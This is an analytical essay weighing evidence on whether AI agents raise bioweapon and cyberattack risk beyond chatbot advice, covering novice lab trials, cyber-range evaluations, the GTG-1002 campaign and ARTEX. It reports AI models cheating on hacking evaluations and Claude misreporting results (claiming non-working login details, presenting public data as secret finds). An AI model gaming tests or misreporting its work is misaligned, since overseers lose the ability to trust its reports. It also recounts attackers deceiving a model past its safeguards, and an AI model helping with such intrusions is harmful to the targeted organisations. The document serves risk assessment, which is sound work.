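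Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. From his case and past efforts to document how to produce viruses, they derive a list of "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on their test case, the recovery of live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In the abstract of the first version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they add that it may already be too late for better tests to help.

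This argument concerns models that only give information, and extending it to agents is an inference. If a motivated person can already do the work with a chatbot's guidance, an agent can save that person time and effort but doesn't make the work newly possible. On this view, execution is a difference of degree because the large change came earlier, when guidance became good enough for such a person to do the work.

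The conversations show that the models could describe the right steps, but not what a novice would achieve with those descriptions in a laboratory, which was the point in dispute. Breivik's case does involve real physical work, but it is a single case, selected because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. He also did it without AI. If web pages were enough for someone so persistent, a chatbot would have added little for him and would mainly affect people who give up more easily.

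His choice of weapon also fits the argument poorly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, significant parts of the treatise he left behind discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but he used none of them. We can't be sure why, but Olvera's account, in which attackers choose the cheaper and more predictable weapon, would explain it.

### What counts as tacit

Part of the dispute is about how to define tacit knowledge. According to the commentary, Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that people can't easily articulate, which is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They break what biologists call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model might be able to explain each of them.

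Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this kind of definition. She accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit, typically when scientists work side by side, but she describes other kinds. People acquire personal skills over years of practice and may not know they have them. A team that works on one project develops communal knowledge, which no member holds alone and which tends to disappear when the team separates. An organisation's habits and division of work also contain knowledge. Egert gives an example of how little of this gets into print. One well-known influenza study took ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team, but the published article was eight pages long.

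Tests of AI models mostly measure the narrower kind of tacit knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, counts the knowledge needed to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment as tacit. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio released a harder troubleshooting test of hands-on virology knowledge, and OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. Transformer reports that the result initially shocked the researchers. One of them, Jasper Götting, came to think that people call this knowledge tacit because, unlike a language model, they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them.

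That result is good evidence for Brent and McKelvey's argument as it applies to troubleshooting. Experts had believed this knowledge came only with experience, and a model trained largely on text had it. But tests like this don't measure whether someone can carry out the remedy.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Can words carry it? | Could an agent without hands supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | Working out why an experiment failed | Largely, judging by the troubleshooting test | Yes, but so could a chatbot |
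| Bodily skill | Handling a fragile sample gently enough | Disputed | Only as advice, or through equipment it directs |
| Communal knowledge | Fitting several specialists' work together | No, according to Ouagrham-Gormley | Perhaps for planning and records, but not for what a team learns at the bench |

People who have worked in laboratories disagree about the second row. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that students may need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid properly, and that experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure without thinking. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on the article that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for the vast majority of solutions.

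They also disagreed about why Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack failed. Besides its sarin attack, the cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody, although it had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Olvera attributes the failure to a lack of experience at several stages. The reader called it "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat. A single case, whether a failure or a success, can't settle the disagreement.

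The historical cases are hard to compare because they differ in almost every way. Stepnogorsk had trained staff who were trying to mass-produce a living organism to a military standard. Breivik was an amateur who needed one explosion, and his materials did not mutate or die. Comparing how complicated the two kinds of work are leaves out Olvera's point that a trace of contamination a chemist could ignore may multiply in a culture and ruin it.

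In all of these cases, everyone who succeeded had to practise. Breivik had no teacher and learned by trial and failure, which is a way of acquiring tacit knowledge, so his success does not show that he could do without it. The Stepnogorsk staff had documents that could not answer questions, and nobody knows how much of their five years a good troubleshooting assistant would have saved. The useful question is therefore how far guidance can replace practice, which only experiments with people can measure.

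### What an agent without hands could supply

Attacks on computers and online fraud require little physical skill. A skilled intruder has habits that are hard to explain, but carries them all out through a keyboard, and an agent can practise the same actions and receive the same feedback. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence about organisms gives no reason to expect agents to fail at these tasks. Physical attacks do require unwritten skills, even outside biology. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, militants with experience of guerrilla war often lacked the local knowledge and street sense needed for an attack in a Western city.

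In a laboratory, an agent without equipment can plan, order supplies, interpret results and perhaps watch through a camera and correct the user's technique. Such correction would still be guidance, although much better than a protocol provides. The October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) took a middle position, saying that partial automation might spread some of the specialised knowledge and laboratory skill whose absence has held people back, but that tests may not capture the full complexity of real weapons development.

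The two views lead to opposite conclusions about a machine that could do the bench work itself. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that words can't carry the skill, even a perfect adviser would leave a novice stuck, while a machine that did the work could succeed, which would meet the standard for a difference in kind. She would probably answer that such a machine needs skilled users too, since her book criticises the idea that new equipment is a black box that anyone can operate. On her view, then, today's agents have not met that standard. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the adviser is enough and the machine only saves effort. Their view implies that, as far as skill is concerned, moving from advice to execution can't be a difference in kind.

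Neither view says much about the labour and the helpers that an agent might also replace.

### Five points of disagreement

The automation argument and the two views that oppose it disagree on five points that evidence can test.

- **Whether people fail at acting on advice.** Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to fail, and Brent and McKelvey expect motivated ones to succeed. The automation argument needs them to fail at steps that an agent could take over. Active Site, a non-profit, has tested novices in a laboratory.
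- **Whether agents finish whole attacks on computers.** This is where the automation argument should be easiest to confirm, because hands and materials matter least. If agents regularly stall and need an expert to rescue them, skill is still scarce even there.
- **Whether execution reaches physical work.** The hardest steps in biology may still need skilled hands, which automated laboratories could change.
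- **Whether execution adds attackers.** Proponents expect newcomers and many more attempts. Those who think that the wish to do harm is scarce expect the same people to do somewhat more, or to keep using bombs and guns.
- **Whether execution is easier to stop.** An agent has to act through accounts, networks and suppliers, which gives defenders more places to intervene than a conversation does. That would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, unless the agent works faster than anyone can respond or runs on a model that no company controls.

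## Whether people fail when AI only advises them

A novice who follows a chatbot's advice can fail for different reasons. The advice may be wrong. The model may be able to give the right answer, but the novice may not ask the right question or believe the reply. Or the novice may know what to do and still do it badly.

How much automation would help depends on why the person failed. If the model's advice was wrong, an agent built on the same model would often repeat the mistake, although it might catch some mistakes by testing its own work. Replacing the person helps much more if the model was right and the person asked badly, doubted the answer or worked clumsily. In a laboratory, though, an agent could make up for clumsy hands only by directing equipment.

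### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the methods involved. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

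Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. For each task, they received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but couldn't ask another person for help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

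The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed a core series: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

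| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without it (p = 0.025).

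Hong and colleagues overstate these results when they write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". They tested only for a benefit from AI, which makes a low p-value easier to reach, and did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The simplest correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the other group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped novices get started and make more progress, even on tasks that few people in either group finished.

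Because successes were rare, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI moderately lowering the success rate, raising it to more than two and a half times as high, or anything in between. The estimated probability that AI helps was 85.5%.

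The internet-only results also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge, because they count against the idea that novices can't learn basic laboratory skills from public sources. More than half of this group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Five people in the group completed the whole core sequence with neither a teacher nor AI. These results are much weaker evidence about whether novices could make a weapon, because Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, set the steps as separate exercises, and chose a virus generally considered simpler to produce than influenza. The trial also left out the later stages of weapons work.

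### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were about 6%, and the total of nine successes was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

A standard formula shows how large. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

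*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figure 1.645 comes from the trial's 5% threshold for significance, and 1.282 from requiring a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With *p*₁ at 6.6% and *p*₂ at 23%, the formula gives 76 people per group, almost exactly the number in the trial. So AI would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 23% for the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance, a rise to about 20% would have been enough. The trial's test is somewhat stricter than this formula when numbers are small, so the true thresholds are probably a little higher.

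The study could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Such an increase would matter a great deal for misuse, because expected harm would double too.

The trial ruled out the largest effects that people had predicted. With 4 of 77 people succeeding, the underlying success rate is likely to be between about 2% and 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters expected. METR (2026), which tests AI models and had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, reported that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result. It also gave 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A rise of that size, which would have brought the success rate to about 22%, is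 close to the smallest effect this trial could reliably detect.

An average can also obscure how the most capable people did, which matters most for misuse because an attack needs only one capable person. In the internet-only group, successes were concentrated in a few people. About nine produced the virus, and five of those nine also completed the cloning task, which only 18% of the whole group managed. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that AI gave a bigger boost to participants who scored higher on a reasoning test, but only cell culture had enough successes to check this.

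### Smaller laboratory studies

Earlier hands-on studies can't fill the gap, because they were even smaller or much shorter. The best documented is a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common three-day task, making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's model o1, and five had only the internet.

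On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three for the other group, but its counts add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do alone.

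The pilot is more useful for its account of how the advice failed. While preparing it, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, which often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Manual skill would not have helped them follow that instruction. In the final version, participants complained that o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed the work down. Those answers may have been right, but novices still had to find the part that mattered. An agent that could operate the equipment would not need to explain the steps to a novice, but it would still need to identify the controls correctly.

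The British government's AI Security Institute has also studied laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues count its research among the small or short studies that came before theirs. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding concerns the quality of the advice, and the trials in Cambridge and Los Alamos show that much can still go wrong when people try to get a result from a protocol.

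### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

At first, the Active Site results seemed to support the view that words can't teach laboratory skill. The models had beaten experts on written tests, yet novices who could consult them for eight weeks were no more likely to finish than novices who couldn't. Some of what participants reported fits this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

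The way people used the models may also have limited their results. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. METR suggested that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, so the trial may have understated how much the models could help a practised user. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. This suggests that too little use was not the main problem.

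Early evidence also suggested that the models were giving bad advice. Participants got workable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers about molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

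A later reanalysis tried to measure how much of the failure was due to the advice. It focused on participants' choice of which pieces of DNA to combine in the cloning task and which method to use. They had to make this choice before any laboratory work and could do so entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of these as choosing correctly. Only 12 people succeeded, so it seemed that 44 had chosen correctly and then failed in the laboratory.

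In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat logs. They found that many people counted as correct had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

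Only 29 people therefore had a workable plan, not 56, so the 12 successes represent a success rate of up to 41% at the hands-on stage instead of 21%. More than half of the 60 had already made a mistake that no lab skill could have corrected. The models frequently gave incorrect advice in the chat logs, so much of the blame shifts from the novices' lab work to that advice.

Poor choices don't explain all the failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who chose well may also have been more able or more careful in general, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. They also examined only the AI group, so their figures can't show whether the models led people to worse choices than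 the internet did. Hong and colleagues had found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis casts doubt on that measure.

If correct advice had let all 60 people start with a workable plan, and they had then done as well as the 29, a rough calculation suggests that about 25 would have succeeded at cloning. That is 32% of the AI group, twice the actual rate and well above the internet-only group's 18%. Even if better advice had also doubled the number who finished the whole core sequence, the researchers would probably not have detected the difference. The trial's failure to find uplift therefore doesn't rule out a large benefit from better advice.

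The reanalysis supports the automation argument less than the original result seemed to. An agent running the same models would have started from the same wrong answers, although with suitable software it might have tested a choice before acting on it. A chatbot that gave the right answer would have solved the problem without carrying out any tasks. The 17 who failed despite having a workable plan are better evidence for the value of execution, because something went wrong after the planning. But an agent would have needed laboratory equipment to do the work for them.

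Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that these models handle poorly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did. If so, bad advice and poorly written questions should hold novices back less when they use newer models. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but it predicts how people will perform from tests of models, and the same kind of prediction was badly wrong in 2025.

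SecureBio had taken a position on the question nine days before the reanalysis appeared. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argued that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that the profession risks relying too much on inexperience for protection. Mak is an author of both articles, which is a reason to want someone else to check how the researchers classified the notebooks. It gives little reason to doubt the main correction, since requesting the right pieces along with several wrong ones is clearly different from choosing the right ones.

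### Novices and models at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the whole task was done on a computer (in silico), without handling biological materials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and each typically did one longer coding task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

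According to the abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task for which every participant received the scientific paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned a search for the right source into an exercise in reading it, and so removed much of what AI had to offer. (They had also accidentally left a section out of the instructions for this task.)

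On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, the assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices' results on these written tests come from just ten people.

The models often did better without the novices, which is the most important result for the automation argument. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and models working alone scored 49%. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues think the novices relied on the models too little. Most novices with AI tried to check its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better.

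The pattern had exceptions. On a test about human pathogens, assisted novices and models averaged about the same score, 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on less structured problems. A simpler possible explanation is that a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

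These results show that a novice can make an AI system's answers worse. Once someone has written a clear biology question with a right answer, the AI often answers it better without the novice. The automation argument implies this result for steps that consist of analysis.

But this removes the person only in a limited sense. Experts had written the questions, so the models did not have to work out what to ask, and no one had to carry out the answers. The novices could have matched the models without an agent, by pasting in each question and copying the reply. Someone who received perfect advice and followed it would have done no worse than the models, so the gap between assisted novices and models is a difference of degree.

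Advising people to rely more on the model also makes sense only when the model is usually right. In the cloning task, deferring to it would often have meant using the wrong pieces with more confidence. A novice can't easily tell whether the model is usually right on a given task, and an agent may not be able to either.

The gap between people and models may have grown since. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test, about twice the 28% that novices scored with AI help. But those novices used older models, so measuring the effect of removing the human would require testing novices with the latest ones.

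*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the Active Site trial, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The difference is real but smaller than it looks from the headline figures, 4.16 for the computer tasks and 1.42 for the laboratory work. The laboratory figure is a ratio of success rates, and the same ratio for the computer tasks is about 3.5. The two studies also used different people and tasks.

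The reanalysis also makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to physical work, since many of the laboratory participants failed at a step that can be done on a computer. The two studies are easier to reconcile if we look at how often people were right instead of how much they improved. AI made the novices in the computer study several times as accurate, but more than four in five of their answers were still wrong. A laboratory project that depends on several such answers can easily fail, even if each answer is more likely to be right than one the novice found alone.

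### Experts and newer models

Novices were the wrong people to test if the main danger comes from skilled attackers. An expert is more likely to notice a wrong answer, knows what to ask next and has the practical skill to use a good suggestion. In OpenAI's early trial, biologists appeared to gain more from the AI than students did.

Anthropic reports its own trials in system cards, the documents it publishes alongside its models. According to Zhang and colleagues, early trials found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In later trials with experts, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virus reconstruction exercise as those with only the internet. In the trials reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts with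 AI earned 64% of the available points for their plans and those without it earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

These are the strongest results so far for advice to skilled people, but they concern written work and come from the company that makes the models. They also suggest that the people who gain from AI advice may not be the ones the automation argument is mainly about. A trained biologist can carry out a better plan without relying on an agent for skill, though an agent might still save them labour or replace a colleague. An agent's value to a novice depends much more on whether it can do the lab work.

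No laboratory trial of novices or experts using 2026 models appears to have been published. The September 2026 review still relied on the Active Site trial to describe what novices can do in a laboratory. METR had called for a new trial every six months and noted that four new leading models came out while that one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although METR considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The only evidence that 2026 models would help novices more in the laboratory is therefore that the models give better answers.

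## Whether agents can carry through an attack on computers

An attack on a computer network requires no manual skill, because each step is a command that a program can issue as well as a person can. Such attacks are therefore the clearest test of the automation argument.

### Thirty-two steps to take over a company

Researchers test agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of virtual computers with their own accounts, files and security flaws. They give the agent a goal, hacking tools, a starting point and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They then record how far the agent gets through the attack. In an older kind of test, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a single system. A range also tests whether the agent can use what it learned on one machine to get into the next.

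Much of the public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

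An agent that completes an average of 16 of an attack's 32 steps is of little use to a novice who can't continue from where it stops, but it could save a skilled intruder hours of work. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts still completed about 18 steps on average, if we work backwards from the published figures.

A 30% success rate is more useful than it sounds if the attacker can try again. Three independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success, and five would give 83%. In a real company, though, a failed attempt may alert the security staff.

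Later models did better. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. By the summer, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones.

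The range leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The range has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

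### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by its estimate of how long the task would take a human expert. These tasks are narrower, and each is set on a self-contained system. A model's time horizon at 80% reliability is the length of task at which it succeeds four times out of five. AISI put this time horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

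In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

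The recent estimates are rough because the tests have become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they can't be used to find its limit. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. This cap understates what the models can do but makes them easier to compare over time.

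### A network with no planted way in

AISI had placed the flaws in The Last Ones deliberately, so its researchers knew that a route to the goal existed. It built no such route into its next published test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a more secure network at a fictional company that does sensitive research. The agent started without any login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

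GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, failed every time, but the two Astra models succeeded in every run that wasn't interrupted. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None |
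| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

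How the models did it bears on the claim that agents can correct their own errors. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they received the objective and nothing else. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been its fastest run.)

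Several things made the test easier than a real attack. Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly on simulated computers. An error in the setup let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

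AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported. This is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the missing defenders and the setup error may have made success easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security.

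In a separate evaluation, the AI security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The two results need not conflict, because a network described as "hardened" can have strong protections and still fall short of what another tester would call fully hardened. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks but 52% at evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, recent progress has been greatest in the skills the ranges measure and smallest in evading detection, which they mostly don't test.

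Test scores can also mislead if a model takes a shortcut that wouldn't exist outside the test. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Researchers therefore have to check how a model reached the goal as well as whether it did. This can be difficult even without cheating, as when the setup error in Zero Energy gave the models a way in that its builders hadn't intended.

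The Astra models had their safeguards switched off for the test, so an ordinary user could not have got the same result just by typing in the same goal. That protection may not last. In July, AISI found that leading models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at such tasks. Haigh expects downloadable models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

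In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a handful of them.

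Anthropic claims in its report that AI executed 80–90% of the tactical operations. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested them, collected login details and sorted through stolen data. People chose the targets, built the system that connected Claude to ordinary security tools, and deceived it about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and what data to take. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

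Those decisions took little time, but some needed knowledge. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the operators mostly told Claude to continue or stop, and sometimes questioned a result that didn't look right. Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A novice who believed such reports would have wasted time on them or thought the operation had succeeded.

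Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as important as Anthropic suggested. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get models to do what other users couldn't. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could use to check its account.

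Beaumont's objection is compatible with the report, which said that the group relied mainly on existing tools and that the novelty lay in the automation. AISI's later measurements give some support to Tentler's doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign, could reliably complete only tasks that take an expert up to about 16 minutes, at least with a small token budget. That limit fits better with a campaign in which skilled people divided the work into pieces, checked the results and failed to enter most of their targets than with one in which an agent needed only to be told which company to attack.

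A state-backed group with the skill to build and supervise the system carried out this attack. If Anthropic's account is right, the AI's ability to carry out tasks let skilled people attack more organisations with less work. Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this, but the case doesn't show that.

### Attacks with a ready-made agent

GTG-1002 had to build its own system, but from July 2026 attackers could download one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, a developer using a pseudonym published ARTEX as a tool for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. ARTEX connects to other companies' models and contains none of its own. The user sets the targets, and the agents plan the attack, carry it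 out and report back. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and other attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

These cases provide better evidence than GTG-1002 that agents can carry out much of a real attack, because several organisations have investigated them independently. But reports disagree about how many customer environments attackers accessed in a campaign against customers of ConnectWise, a software company. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that they gained access to more than 2,250, while Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) describes the same figure as attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of those the attackers tried, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI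 Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

The FBI believes that ARTEX allows people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* lists four Chinese and two North Korean groups that Microsoft had observed using it. These are the users whose skill is best documented. Microsoft also found that ARTEX introduces no new techniques. Groups like these could already break into networks, so ARTEX presumably saves them labour and time.

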